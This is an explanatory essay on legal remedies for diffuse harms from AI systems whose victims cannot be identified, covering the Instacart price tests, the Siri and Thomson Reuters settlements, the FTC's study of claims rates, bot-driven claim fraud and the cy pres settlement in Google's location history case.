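# Redress for Diffuse Harms from AI Systems When Victims Cannot Be Identified

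## When and why the victims of an AI system cannot be identified

Redress is what a wrongdoer, a court or a government does for people after a harm, such as paying them, correcting a decision or ending the harmful practice. Courts mostly design it for a known victim who comes forward, proves a loss and collects money. Harm from AI systems often falls on millions of people, when one piece of software repeats the same small error or applies the same unfair rule to all of them, and afterwards nobody can list the victims. Lawyers faced versions of this problem well before AI, in disputes over cable bills, sales calls and radiation at work, and many of the remedies now available come from those disputes.

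In December 2025 three American groups (Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union) published a test of prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Quartz reported that 437 shoppers in four cities filled online carts at the same time, and that almost three-quarters of the items came up at more than one price, some at as many as five. The differences came from Eversight, an AI-driven tool that let retailers run random price tests. According to CTV News, some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others for the same goods in the same store, and Instacart had stated on its own website that shoppers were not aware of the experiments. Consumer Reports' *Groceries* (2025) estimated that the differences could amount to about $1,200 a year for a household of four. Instacart called them "negligible". Groundwork Collaborative's *Following Groundwork’s Bombshell Report,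 FTC Opens Investigation Into Instacart Price Experimentation* (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation on December 17. Instacart ended the tests five days later.

If Instacart owes shoppers anything, it is hard to tell whom it should pay, because the same shopper may have been given a high price for eggs and a low one for bread. Before anyone could calculate a loss, somebody would have to decide whether the right price was the lowest, the average, or the one on the store's shelf. Common Dreams reported that Instacart denied basing prices on personal data, demographics or shopping behavior. If that is true, chance alone determined who lost money, and no neighborhood or income group could stand in for the victims.

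### Diffuse harm and five ways of losing the victim

A diffuse harm is spread over many people, usually in amounts too small for each of them to sue over alone, or falls on something they share. An unidentifiable victim is a person whom the conduct harmed, or may have harmed, but whom nobody can single out from the available records and evidence. Diffuse harms and unidentifiable victims often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a phone company overcharges many customers by two dollars each, the harm is diffuse, but every victim is on the company's billing list. A victim can also be unidentifiable when the harm is serious and individual, as when a worker has cancer and may never find out whether radiation caused it.

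Victims may be impossible to identify for at least five reasons, and the reason matters because a remedy that works for one can be useless for another.

Some AI systems keep no record of whom they affected. Imagine a billboard with a camera that guesses the age and mood of each passer-by, picks an advertisement to match, and stores only daily totals. Neither its owner nor a court could identify the people it had scanned. (A later section discusses real cameras in the São Paulo metro.) Fraud with AI-generated content raises a related difficulty on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that such harms are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is still limited.

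Purchase records may not show which customers an AI system harmed. Apple's voice assistant Siri is meant to start listening when its owner says "Hey Siri". In *Lopez v. Apple*, which ended in a $95 million settlement, users alleged that it also started by accident and captured private conversations. The *Lopez v Apple Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers owners and buyers of Siri devices whose confidential conversations Apple obtained through an "unintended Siri activation" over a period of about ten years. A list of iPhone buyers does not show whose Siri activated during a private conversation, so claimants had to state under oath that an accidental activation had happened on their device (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

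A case without AI shows more clearly how many people can go unpaid because of this kind of mismatch. A jury found the satellite television company Dish Network responsible for 51,119 illegal sales calls to 18,066 home numbers. According to Judge Eagles's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, existing data identified 11,239 of the people behind those numbers without contradiction, and they did not have to file anything. The other 6,827 had to make a claim, but only 1,958 valid claims came in. The remaining 4,869 people went unpaid, although the court had every phone number called and each call was worth $812.99 after fees.

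Some victims cannot be identified because they never learn of the harm. The records may be perfect, but the wrongdoer holds them. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) calls this the "knowledge gap problem". AI systems are opaque and their operators often do not disclose that they use them, so a person turned down or overcharged has no reason to suspect software. The Instacart shoppers were in this position until somebody compared screens. An applicant for public benefits whose file an algorithm has scored is in the same position. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing this directive states that it creates no enforceable right. An applicant whose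 agency forgets the notice therefore cannot enforce the requirement, and probably does not know that a notice was due.

**Harm known only as a raised rate of injury.** Suppose a video app's recommendation algorithm raises the number of eating disorders among its teenage users from 100 to 120 in every 10,000. Statisticians can be confident that the algorithm made about twenty of the 120 ill. Doctors cannot tell which twenty, because their illness looks the same as that of the hundred who would have fallen ill anyway. If nothing else distinguishes them, each of the 120 has a one in six chance of being a victim of the app, a figure called the probability of causation. Better records would not identify the victims, because no record can show what would have happened to each teenager without the app.

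Some AI harms have no identifiable victim because they damage a good that everyone shares. Smuha separates harm to individuals, harm to a group (the sum of harms to its members) and harm to society, which goes beyond any such sum. A biased facial recognition system wrongs the people it misjudges, but it also damages the interest that everyone, including people it never scans, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Her other examples are voter manipulation, which injures democracy, and opaque software in public offices, which weakens the rule of law. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) cites a smaller example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court penalized two lawyers and their firm for a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The other side lost some time, but everyone who goes to court depends on citations being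 real, and nobody could claim compensation for the damage to that shared interest.

This last kind of harm is especially hard to address under European law. Heidi Lund argues in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's trade agency, that EU rules cover technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, but not the accumulated effects of lawful AI systems.

### How a class action becomes a settlement

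Even a victim who knows of the harm and can prove it will seldom sue over a thirty-dollar loss. Smuha calls this the "threshold problem". AI makes it worse by raising the cost of proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on liability for AI-run legal services, argues that cases involving opaque systems require so much technical expertise and costly disclosure that individual claims are often not worth bringing, and the law is underenforced as a result.

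The American response is the class action, in which a few named people sue for a whole group and the result binds every member who does not opt out. Class actions are already a normal way to bring complaints about AI. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, reviewed 559 federal court opinions involving AI and found that 37 of the 150 plaintiffs they counted as individuals represented class-action groups. They also concluded that outcomes depend less on where AI has done harm than on which harms existing statutes cover.

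The Siri case followed the usual course of a class action. Three named plaintiffs sued on behalf of everyone in their position, and the two sides fought over documents and witnesses for nearly six years before settling instead of going to trial. A judge must approve such a settlement because it disposes of the rights of people who took no part in the case. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* records that the judge gave preliminary approval on February 10, 2025. According to AARP, the American association for older people, notices then went out by email and postcard, and people had until July 2 to file a claim. At this stage, class members can file a claim, object, leave the class and keep the right to sue, or do nothing. Those who do nothing usually get no money and lose the right to sue. *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation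 for $95 Million*, published by the plaintiffs' law firm, Lowey Dannenberg, reports that final approval came on October 16.

Lawyers' fees come out of the settlement fund before the class is paid. *Plaintiffs' Counsel's Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Expenses* (2025) requests 30% of the fund, or $28.5 million, though the federal appeals court for the western states treats 25% as presumptively reasonable. It also requests $916,125.83 in expenses and $10,000 for each named plaintiff. According to the motion, the settlement is roughly a tenth of the damages the class might have won.

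### Where unclaimed money goes

Most people who could file a claim don't (the next section has the figures), so nearly every large settlement has money left over. In the Dish case, Eagles listed the four usual ways to dispose of such money.

Unclaimed money can go to the people who did claim, in larger shares. This keeps the money inside the class, but it pays some members more because others did not claim. *No Claim, No Gain*, a student note in the *California Law Review*, points out that the named plaintiffs are therefore better off when fewer of the other victims hear about the case.

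Unclaimed money can go to nonprofits whose work is meant to benefit the victims indirectly. Lawyers call this cy pres, from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible". A later section covers the dispute over when a judge may allow it. Eagles chose cy pres for the roughly $10.8 million that Dish's victims had not claimed.

The state can take unclaimed money, a process called escheat. Under federal law, money that has gone unclaimed in a court for five years passes to the Treasury, though the owner can still petition for it. Eagles rejected this option because Congress might spend the money on anything, with no guarantee that it would benefit any victim of sales calls.

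The money can also return to the defendant, a practice known as reversion. The standard bad example, described in *No Claim, No Gain*, is the cable company Comcast, which settled a dispute over charges to nearly 3.5 million customers for $15.5 million. Only 20,262 people filed claims. Comcast paid out $498,241, about 3% of the announced sum, and kept the rest. More than half of the payout was in movie rental credits. Defenders of reversion reply that a company should not have to pay for claims nobody has made. Some judges add that reversion leads to more generous offers, but *No Claim, No Gain* finds no support for that in the data. Reversion also gives a company an incentive to let notices land in spam folders, because it keeps whatever goes unclaimed.

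Fewer of these options remain when nobody in the class can be found. *Confounding Interests* (2024) argues that redistribution, escheat to the state and reversion are useful only where class members can be notified, and that giving the money to nonprofits was therefore probably the best option in a case over Google Street View with about sixty million class members. That must be right for redistribution, which needs claimants. It is less clear for escheat, because a treasury can take the money without knowing who the victims are. Whether it should depends on who would spend the money better.

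A settlement's cost to the company depends on what happens to the unclaimed money. In a hypothetical case, an app overcharges a million users by $10 each, and the company settles for "up to $10 million". Only 50,000 users claim their $10. Ignoring legal fees, the company pays $500,000 if it keeps the unclaimed money and $10 million if it doesn't.

- In a **claims-made settlement**, the company pays only for the claims filed: 50,000 times $10, or $500,000.
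- In a **common fund**, the company pays $10 million however many people claim. The claimants might get $200 each, or they might get their $10 each while the other $9.5 million goes to nonprofits or the state.

A user who receives $10 cannot tell which of the two agreements it came from, yet one cost the company twenty times as much as the other. A common fund with a reversion clause, which returns unclaimed money to the company, costs as little as the claims-made deal. If the lawyers' fee is 25% of the announced $10 million, they collect $2.5 million under either agreement. That is five times what their clients get under the claims-made deal, and because the fee doesn't depend on the number of claims, the lawyers have little reason to look for more claimants.

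### Compensation, deterrence and stopping the conduct

*No Claim, No Gain* gives the two usual purposes of a consumer class action as relief for the people harmed and deterrence of similar behavior. Compensation depends on what the victims receive, but deterrence depends on what a company expects to pay, whoever gets the money, because that expectation affects how careful the company is beforehand. Stopping the conduct should be a third aim, since a company can pay for a harmful practice and continue it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, similarly distinguish between halting, correcting, compensating for and preventing harm in AI supply chains.

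One design rarely serves all three aims equally. Instacart's price tests stopped within two weeks of the report on them, but ending a test does not refund anyone who paid too much. In the Siri case, Apple paid a fixed $95 million, from which each claimant could get at most $20 per device. It also agreed to delete recordings collected before October 2019 and to tell users more clearly what it keeps. Where the harm is to a shared good, compensation in the ordinary sense may be meaningless, and a remedy has to be justified by the other two aims.

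### How often victims of AI incidents get paid

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct count of what happened after AI incidents. It covers 1,060 incidents entered before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public repository of AI failures and controversies. The researchers identified ten kinds of action from 200 incidents with a substantial response, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to check every incident for each kind. The people harmed received compensation, meaning money or material help and not fines paid to a regulator, in 65 incidents (6.13%). AI companies provided it in 53 of them. The party responsible made a public statement in 541 incidents, and 121 ended with the removal of content or the recall of a product.

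The figure of 65 is rough. The model agreed with human coders about compensation in 16 of 20 test cases, too small a sample to show whether 65 is too high or too low. Many of the lawsuits in the repository were also unresolved when the study ended, so some payments will have come later. The incidents come mostly from news coverage, which favors famous cases and misses quiet refunds. Popchanovska and colleagues, who worked with 9,705 entries from AIAAIC and two similar databases, note that settlements are more often public than engineering fixes, so news-based data probably understate repairs more than payouts. They also warn that a reported payment may never have been made.

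The 6.13% figure is a share of incidents, so it doesn't measure how many victims in each incident received money or how much of their loss it covered. The 65 incidents include one in which a Milan court ordered Google to pay a single entrepreneur €3,800 over autocomplete suggestions, and another in which a background-check company provided $10.5 million in relief for customers affected by inaccurate reports.

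## The FTC study of 149 settlements: how few people claim

Class actions leave better records of who got paid than AI incidents do, because claims administrators, the companies that run the payouts, log every notice they send and every claim they receive. Little of this information is public, so the FTC ordered seven of the largest administrators in the United States to provide data. Based on their responses, the FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) provides the most detailed evidence on how many people ask for settlement money.

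### What the FTC counted

Each administrator had to report its ten largest consumer settlements, measured by the number of notices, for each year from 2013 to 2015. The FTC asked for cases that had a claims process and in which at least some class members received a letter, postcard or email. Administrators with too few such cases could add cases from neighboring years, cases from state courts or settlements that paid people automatically. FTC staff then removed 50 cases that did not fit or lacked usable figures, which left 149. In 119 of these, everyone had to file a claim to get money; in 21, nobody had to; and in the other nine, only some people had to.

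The cases concern overdraft fees, debt collection, misleading product descriptions and similar disputes, so the study is evidence about claiming in general, not about AI. The FTC calls any settlement with a claim form "claims-made", even if the defendant pays a fixed sum. The figures therefore show how people respond when they have to claim, but not who kept the unclaimed money.

### Why the median is 9% and the mean 4%

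The FTC calculated a claims rate for each settlement by dividing the number of claims filed by the number of people who received a notice directly. The median rate was 9%, and the mean weighted by the number of people notified was 4%. The rate was 2% or less in the lowest tenth of settlements and at least 34% in the highest tenth.

The two averages differ because the largest settlements tend to have the lowest claim rates. For example, if 20% of 10,000 people claim in one settlement, 9% of 100,000 in a second, and 3% of 5 million in a third, the median rate is 9%. But only 161,000 of the 5.11 million people have claimed, which is about 3%.

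For a harm spread over millions of people, the 4% figure is the better guide, but even fewer people received money. Administrators approved 86% of the claims, and claimants cashed 77% of the checks. Multiplying the three figures suggests that about 2.6% of the people notified cashed a check, though this is a rough estimate because the figures come from slightly different sets of cases. Only about 0.01% left the class, and 0.0003% objected.

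### How the notice and the payment affect claims

Claims rates depended heavily on how people heard about the settlement. The weighted mean rate was 10% for letters, which usually came with a claim form, 6% for postcards and 3% for emails. Postcards with a tear-off claim form had about the same rate as letters. In the 15 settlements where people received more than one notice, 9% claimed, compared with 4% where they received only one. The largest cases tend to use email because it is cheap, and emails made up more than half of the 105 million notices in the study. In the ten cases with data on open rates, recipients opened only 14% of the emails.

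The FTC warns that the format may not cause these differences. A company that holds its customers' postal addresses may simply have a closer relationship with them. Email cases were still 7.3 percentage points below letters in a regression that held the cases' other recorded features constant. The regression could not adjust for the severity of the harm or the quality of the contact details, because the FTC had no data on either.

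The regression found no significant relationship between payment size and the claims rate, although one would expect more people to claim $200 than $8. Payment size did matter to whether people cashed the checks they received. The table groups settlements by median payment and gives weighted means.

| Median payment | People who claimed | Checks cashed after a claim | Checks cashed when sent automatically |
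|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 | 6% | 68% | 39% |
| $10 to $50 | 4% | 76% | 52% |
| $50 to $100 | 7% | 91% | 81% |
| $100 to $200 | 10% | 92% | 83% |
| More than $200 | 7% | 94% | 75% |

The FTC's most likely explanation is that many people never learned how much they could receive. About a third of the notices gave no estimate of the payment, and many recipients probably did not read the notice.

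The last column rests on only 18 settlements, but it has the most practical importance. Even when the payment was under $10, people cashed 39% of the checks that arrived without their asking. In settlements of the same size that required a claim, 6% claimed and 68% of the claimants' checks were good for a cashing, so about 4% of the people notified got their money. The claim form loses far more people than the small sum does. (A later section describes refunds that needed no claim.)

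The wording about payment was the only feature of the notices that had a significant link with claims. The FTC checked whether notices prominently used words such as "payment", "refund" or "cash", or a dollar amount, rather than phrases like "settlement benefits". Notices with the plain wording had claims rates about 10 percentage points higher. Only 40% of the notices used it, although 94% of the settlements paid cash. The estimate comes from 82 cases and, like the others, may not isolate the effect of the notice, since lawyers who write clear notices may also run better campaigns in other ways.

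Strict paperwork seems to explain less of the low claim rates. Only 5% of claim forms required original receipts or a notary's stamp, and more than half needed just basic contact details. Claim rates were 27 points lower with the strictest forms than with the easiest, a difference just short of statistical significance, but the strictest forms were too rare to be the main reason for low rates overall.

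### The experiment with 8,000 people

To find out why so few people respond to emails, the FTC ran an experiment in January 2018. It showed 8,000 members of an internet panel a picture of an inbox with ten messages. One was about a class action that would pay $100, brought against an invented company called Sonoro Technologies. The FTC randomly varied that email's sender, subject line and text. Participants said which messages they would open and what they thought the class action email was.

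When they saw the email only in an inbox, 38% of people understood what kind of email it was, and 49% did after reading it. Only 41% knew what they had to do to get the refund. Most realized they should fill out a claim form, but many also believed something false, such as that they should complain to customer service or that the money would come automatically.

Changes to the email that improved one result often made another worse. Just over half of the participants said they would open an email with the subject line "Notice of Refund", about twice as many as would open one that named the lawsuit. But more people understood what the email was about when the subject line named the lawsuit. Adding "$100" to the subject line raised the share who took the email for an advertisement from 40% to 52%. When the FTC asked people why they would leave the email unopened, the most common word in their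 answers was "spam". A long, formal text convinced more readers that the email was real, but more of them knew what to do after reading a short list of steps.

The finding about "$100" and the benefit of plain wording about payment can both be true despite their apparent conflict, because the first concerns an email's subject line and the second concerns the text of notices, many of which came on paper. The FTC also cautions against applying the experiment's percentages to the whole population, since the panel was not a random sample and participants saw only a picture of an inbox. People probably also overstated their interest, since 38% said they would open the email but only 14% opened real ones.

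Better notices could therefore help, but probably not enough. In eight of the settlements the FTC studied, the claim form came at the front of the letter or as a pre-addressed postcard, and still only 18% of people claimed.

### Classes that nobody can contact

A more basic limit, for unidentifiable victims, is that every settlement in the study had a list of at least some class members, because the FTC asked for such cases. In 49 of the cases that required claims, lawyers also advertised to people missing from the list. Those people could claim, but the FTC could not count them among the people notified, so their claims raise the calculated claims rate. In eight further cases, there were 2 to 33 times as many claims as notices. The FTC sensibly left these eight out of its main results, but they are the cases most like a harm whose victims nobody can list.

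Two Californians sued Thomson Reuters for selling their data through CLEAR, a research tool containing personal information about millions of people. Nearly everyone in the state was a victim and nobody had a mailing list, a difficulty shared by many AI harms, although this case was about data sales. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) puts the class at about 40 million people and the settlement fund at $27.5 million.

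The administrator, Angeion, relied on advertising. Angeion's online advertisements appeared more than 73 million times and reached an estimated 79% of the class, according to Mura, Wald, Graber and colleagues' *Joint Status Report Regarding Settlement Administration* (2024), filed by both sides' lawyers. Angeion also bought newspaper and search advertisements and hired a lawyer with a following on TikTok. The lawyers had forecast that 1% to 2.5% of the class would claim. By mid-December 2024, they expected 125,000 to 150,000 valid claims, or 0.31% to 0.38% of the class.

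Claim Depot's *Payments Issued in CLEAR Privacy $27.5M Settlement* reports that each valid claimant received $156.09. After court-approved fees and costs, about $19.4 million was left for the class, enough for roughly 124,000 such payments. This means about three in a thousand class members shared all the money. Among the 79% whom the advertising supposedly reached, the rate was about four in a thousand, still far below the 3% claim rate for email notice in the FTC study.

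Judge Edward Chen called the claim rate "disappointing" at the final hearing but approved the settlement. Courthouse News' *Judge approves $27.5 million settlement against Thomson Reuters for selling Californians’ personal data* (2025) reports his reasons: direct notice was impossible without emails or addresses, the class was in effect the general population, and the low rate did not change the total paid out. The total was fixed because the settlement was a common fund, so those who claimed received several times the advertised $19 to $48, but the other 99.7% of the class received no payment.

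Mura and colleagues defended the low rate partly by arguing that the class supported the settlement, since only 60 people had left and nobody had objected. That argument is weak in a case like this one because people who have never heard of a settlement can't object to it. They also noted that the same court had approved settlements with claims rates of 0.14%, 0.17% and 0.16% to 0.28%. These examples show that the Thomson Reuters result was not isolated, but they may not be typical because lawyers chose them to justify a low figure.

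### What other studies found

The FTC report summarizes three earlier studies, which agree with its median, though their evidence is limited. In 2015, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US agency, found a median claims rate of 8% across 105 settlements over financial products. The same year, Brian Fitzpatrick and Robert Gilbert studied 15 settlements over bank overdraft fees. Only two required claims, and in those two, 1.76% and 7.39% of the class received compensation.

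The third study, *Do Class Actions Benefit Class Members?*, is by Mayer Brown, a law firm that defends companies against class actions. It concludes that class actions benefit class members far less than their supporters say. It examined employee and consumer cases from 2009 and identified 40 that settled, but found participation rates for only six. These ranged from 0.000006% to 98.72%, so an average of the six would not be meaningful. Jones Day (2020), by another such firm, found that class members received on average 23% of the money in the settlements it classed as claims-made. The rest went to fees, expenses and nonprofits.

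Some plaintiffs' lawyers also think claims rates are too low, but they blame a lack of effort. Edelson and Hausmann, who work for a firm that brings class actions, contrast two privacy settlements with Facebook. In one, worth $650 million, 22% of the class claimed. In the other, worth $90 million for some 120 million people, the lawyers forecast that less than 5% would claim. Two cases can't show that effort explains the difference, and the first settlement was far larger. Still, 22% is well above the average in the FTC study. The best results come where good records exist. In the Anthropic book settlement, discussed below, claims covered 91.3% of the books.

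More complete figures should eventually come from the federal court that handled the Thomson Reuters case. Under its *Procedural Guidance for Class Action Settlements* (2018), lawyers should forecast the claims rate before a judge first considers a settlement, and name the earlier cases they based the forecast on. After the payout, they should report how the money was distributed, including the number of claims, the median payment, the value of uncashed checks and the sums paid to nonprofits. The court's *Post-Distribution Accounting Form* (2024) has separate lines for the size of the class and the number of people who received a notice. The distinction matters because a respectable share of the people notified can be a tiny share of the whole class.

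Dodson, Walker and Prince (2023) assessed the first three years of these accounts in *Preliminary Report on Class-Action Distributions in the Northern District of California*. They explain that the court introduced the accounts because it is often hard to determine what a settlement has "actually delivered" to the class. Elsewhere, researchers still have to gather the figures themselves. For *The Missing Millions*, Dodson and Grundfest (2024) collected data on 373 settlements by hand to study what happens to leftover money in securities cases.

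Securities cases, in which investors sue a company for misleading them, appear to have much higher claims rates. *Approved Claims Rates in Securities Class Actions*, a 2026 study by Yavorsky, Gemayel and Nguyen for the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, examined 353 settlements from 2015 to 2024 and found a median rate of 44.1% and a mean of 52.3%. But the researchers measured these rates in money, dividing the losses in approved claims by an estimate of all investors' losses, so one pension fund with a large holding can count for more than thousands of small shareholders. The estimate of total losses comes from a model, and when the researchers used the plaintiffs' own estimates instead, the median rose to 62.6%.

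The securities study is more useful for its trend. Yavorsky and colleagues found no clear rise in claim rates over the decade, though rates should have risen if technology had made claiming much easier. The yearly median moved between about 30% and 71% without a pattern.

### Fraudulent claims

Since about 2023, a high number of claims has been a possible sign of fraud. The children's products company Artsana agreed to pay $50 to each buyer of certain car booster seats. It had sold roughly 875,000 seats, but more than 3.3 million claims came in. Reuters (2024) reported that Artsana then asked the court not to approve the settlement, and the court put the deal on hold. In a case over an eyelash serum, about a million customers were affected, but 6.5 million claims came in, and reviewers accepted just over 110,000. In a $45.5 million settlement over Juul e-cigarettes, the administrator judged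 about 80% of 14 million claims likely to be fraudulent.

In the eyelash case, dividing all claims by the number of customers gives a claims rate of 650%, while counting only valid claims gives 11%. Counting invalid claims would have been a harder error to spot in the Thomson Reuters case. Angeion's software blocked 21.6 million claims from automated programs, or bots, and let through 709,785, or 1.8% of the class, which was within the lawyers' forecast of 1% to 2.5%. Staff discovered that most of these were suspicious only when they checked them by hand. When the lawyers then advertised more, including through a paid listing on a website that collects open settlements, another 274,000 claims arrived, and Angeion flagged more than 220,000 of them.

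The FTC's figures predate this surge, and administrators at that time approved most of the claims they received. A newer study that divided all claims filed by all notices sent, as the FTC did, could show a much higher claims rate even if victims were no better off.

Nobody knows how much money fraudulent claims have taken. According to Reuters, the payment company Digital Disbursements counted more than 80 million claims with significant signs of fraud in 2023, over 19,000% more than in 2021. Tremendous, another payment company, flagged 22.8% of claims in 2024 and 2025 payouts as high or medium risk, according to its *Class Action Report 2025* (2025). Both companies earn money from settlement payments, and not every flagged claim is false. But administrators describe the same sudden change. Cameron Azari of the administrator Epiq, quoted in JD Supra, described a typical pattern of a dozen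 claims in the first week, 70,000 in the second and 350,000 in the third.

Efforts to make claiming easier for real victims also made fraud easier. Class Defense Blog's *The Implications of Skyrocketing Fraudulent Claims in Class Action Settlements* (2024), written from the defendants' side, describes how courts came to accept online claims without receipts, and often without a statement under penalty of perjury. Judges had reason to think this was safe because, as the Ontario Bar Association's *Attack of the Bots* puts it, hardly anyone would commit fraud for $5. But one person can now use software to file tens of thousands of $5 claims.

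In a common fund settlement, false claims take money from real victims. If the defendant instead pays for each claim, as Artsana had agreed to do, the defendant bears the cost of false claims and may become less willing to settle.

The problem is worst when victims cannot be identified. An administrator with a customer list can check each name against it, or send every customer a code to enter on the claim form. Without a list, the administrator has to trust claimants or ask for proof. The owner of a Siri device has no receipt for an accidental recording, and a Californian whose data Thomson Reuters sold has probably never seen the file. Plaintiffs' lawyers told Reuters that overly strict checks could shut out real claimants. A statement under penalty of perjury might be a simple compromise, since the FTC found no significant drop in claims where forms required one. That result comes from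 only 51 cases, though, and a threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter someone who files under a stolen name.

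## Google location history and search terms: settlements paid to nonprofits

When nobody has a list of the class, advertising for claimants can attract few victims and many bots, as it did in the Thomson Reuters case. Some lawyers therefore skip the claims process and agree to a cy pres-only settlement, in which everything left after fees and costs goes to nonprofits. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld such a settlement for about 247.7 million people, roughly three-quarters of the US population, whose locations Google had allegedly stored against their wishes. Although the case was not about AI, it is useful for AI harms because Google argued that even its own records could not identify the victims, and many operators of AI systems could argue the same.

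### From charity law to class actions

Cy pres began in the law of charitable gifts. If someone left money to a hospital that had since closed, a court could pass the gift to a similar hospital instead of letting it fail. Its use in class actions is much more recent. Hamilton Lincoln Law Center (2025), a nonprofit law firm that opposes many cy pres settlements, traces that use to a law student's article from the 1970s.

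The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allows a cy pres-only settlement under two conditions, which the opposing opinions in *In re Google Location History Litigation* (Clifton and Forrest, 2026) set out. The money must be "non-distributable", meaning that individual claims would be burdensome to prove or costly to pay. The nonprofits must also have a "substantial nexus" to the case. Their work must address the lawsuit's aims, target the class, and be reasonably certain to benefit class members.

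Courts have not always required such a connection between the class and the recipients. Judge Danielle Forrest's examples include a price-fixing case over NASCAR souvenirs, in which money went to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, and a dispute over models' wages, in which money went to women's organizations although nearly half of the class were men.

As with any class settlement, the judge must also find the deal "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Since 2018, the federal rules have required judges making that decision to consider how effectively the settlement would distribute relief to the class.

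The leading precedent is the Street View case. While photographing streets for its maps, Google's cars also collected data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks, including emails and passwords. Residents could not know whether a car had passed while their network was transmitting something private. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Center, a court-appointed expert spent years examining the old routers of just the named plaintiffs, with inconclusive results. Daily Journal's *Dissent warns Google privacy settlement stretches cy pres too far* (2026) reports that nine nonprofits shared $13 million, about 60 million class members got no money, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the deal in 2021. The case for cy pres was unusually strong because neither the company's records nor the victims' memories could show who had lost anything.

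### The location history settlement

Google used to tell people that if they turned off its Location History setting, "the places you go are no longer stored". In August 2018 journalists reported that Google kept storing them. Users sued for invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment, and the parties settled about five years later. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval* (2024) defines the class as everyone in the United States who used a mobile device and whose location Google stored while the setting was off, at any time from January 2014 until the notices went out in late 2023.

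Google agreed to pay $62 million into a common fund, without admitting wrongdoing. The trial judge, Edward Davila, awarded the class's lawyers $18.6 million in fees (30% of the fund) and $151,756.23 in expenses. The three named plaintiffs got $5,000 each. About $42.64 million was left for 21 nonprofits, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and research centers at Harvard, Yale and MIT. The remaining $0.6 million or so presumably covered notices and administration. Each nonprofit had to submit a plan for using the money to protect privacy, and must report its spending every six months.

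Google also agreed to explain to users how to turn off location tracking and, for at least three years, to keep deleting stored locations by default after no more than 18 months. Hamilton Lincoln Law Center's *Opening Brief of Appellants Andren, Lilley, and St. John* (2024) argues that these promises were worth little, because Google had introduced the 18-month deletion in 2020 and had already promised much of the rest to state governments. Davila considered them meaningful, pointing out, for example, that Google could no longer try to re-identify location data it had made anonymous. Any benefit from the promises went equally to people inside and outside the class.

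In return, every class member who did not opt out lost the right to sue Google over its location tracking in those years. Online advertisements and press releases reached an estimated 80% of the class, but these notices included no claim form. Three people objected, and Hamilton Lincoln took their case to the Ninth Circuit.

### Why the majority approved it

Judge Richard Clifton, writing for himself and Judge Jay Bybee, started with the size of the payments. If 247.7 million people shared $62 million, each would get about 25 cents, or about 17 cents after the lawyers were paid. The Ninth Circuit had already accepted that similar sums were too small to distribute. They were about 22 cents per person in Street View and about $1.80 in *Lane v. Facebook*, an earlier privacy case in which 3.6 million people would have shared $6.5 million.

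The objectors replied that hardly anyone files a claim, so those who did would get far more than 25 cents. If 1.5% of the class filed, each claimant would receive just under $17 before costs. Clifton answered that this "leaves out 98.5% of class members". He argued that a nonprofit's privacy work indirectly benefits the whole class, including people who would never have filed a claim, while a claims process would favor "the noisy few".

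Clifton also saw no way to verify claims of class membership. Google had submitted evidence that it could not reliably match its data to people, partly because people may have several accounts or share one. The objectors suggested that class members could identify themselves, but proposed no way to verify their claims. Clifton wrote that paying people outside the class does nothing for its members.

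The cost of a claims process was another reason against it. Davila had relied on estimates that it would cost $1.9 million if 1% of the class filed claims, $4 million at 3% and $8.2 million at 7%. Clifton thought the class would benefit more if nonprofits spent that money on privacy than if it went to administrators and their suppliers.

The objectors' most ambitious argument was that the 2018 change to the rules prohibits any settlement fund that pays nothing to the class when payment is feasible. Hamilton Lincoln Law Center argued that a judge would have to reject a settlement that required each claimant to write a poem in Aramaic, because that would be an ineffective way to distribute money, so it would be absurd to approve a settlement under which nobody can collect at all. Google replied that the change applies only where there are claims to process. The judges did not go as far as Google,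 but all three refused to read the rule as a ban on cy pres-only settlements, since the court had upheld the Street View settlement after the rule changed.

The ruling is narrow. The majority reviewed whether Davila had applied the right legal standard and avoided clear errors of fact, so it did not have to decide that nonprofits were the best use of the money. A trial judge who rejected a similar settlement and told the parties to try a claims process might well be upheld too.

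### Judge Forrest's dissent

Forrest accepted that a whole fund may sometimes go to nonprofits, but only when paying the class is infeasible. Nobody had tried to pay the class in this case. She rejected each of Davila's three reasons.

Unlike Street View victims, who had no way to identify themselves, phone users may remember, or be able to find out, whether Location History was off. Forrest thought a sworn statement might be enough to establish class membership, backed by the usual checks, such as audits and sampling for fraud. She also thought the objectors should not have to design a verification system when Google had not explained why ordinary methods would fail.

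Clifton reasonably replied that Forrest relied on a case about cooking oil, and that checking whether someone bought a bottle of oil is different from checking a phone setting from 2015. But the size of the class makes the problem smaller than he suggested. If three-quarters of the population belongs to it, a randomly chosen adult with a smartphone is probably a member. The administrator would mainly need to check that each claimant is a real person who has not already claimed. The bots in the Thomson Reuters case show that this is difficult, but it is not impossible in the way that Street View was. The Siri settlement relied on sworn statements that were no easier to check.

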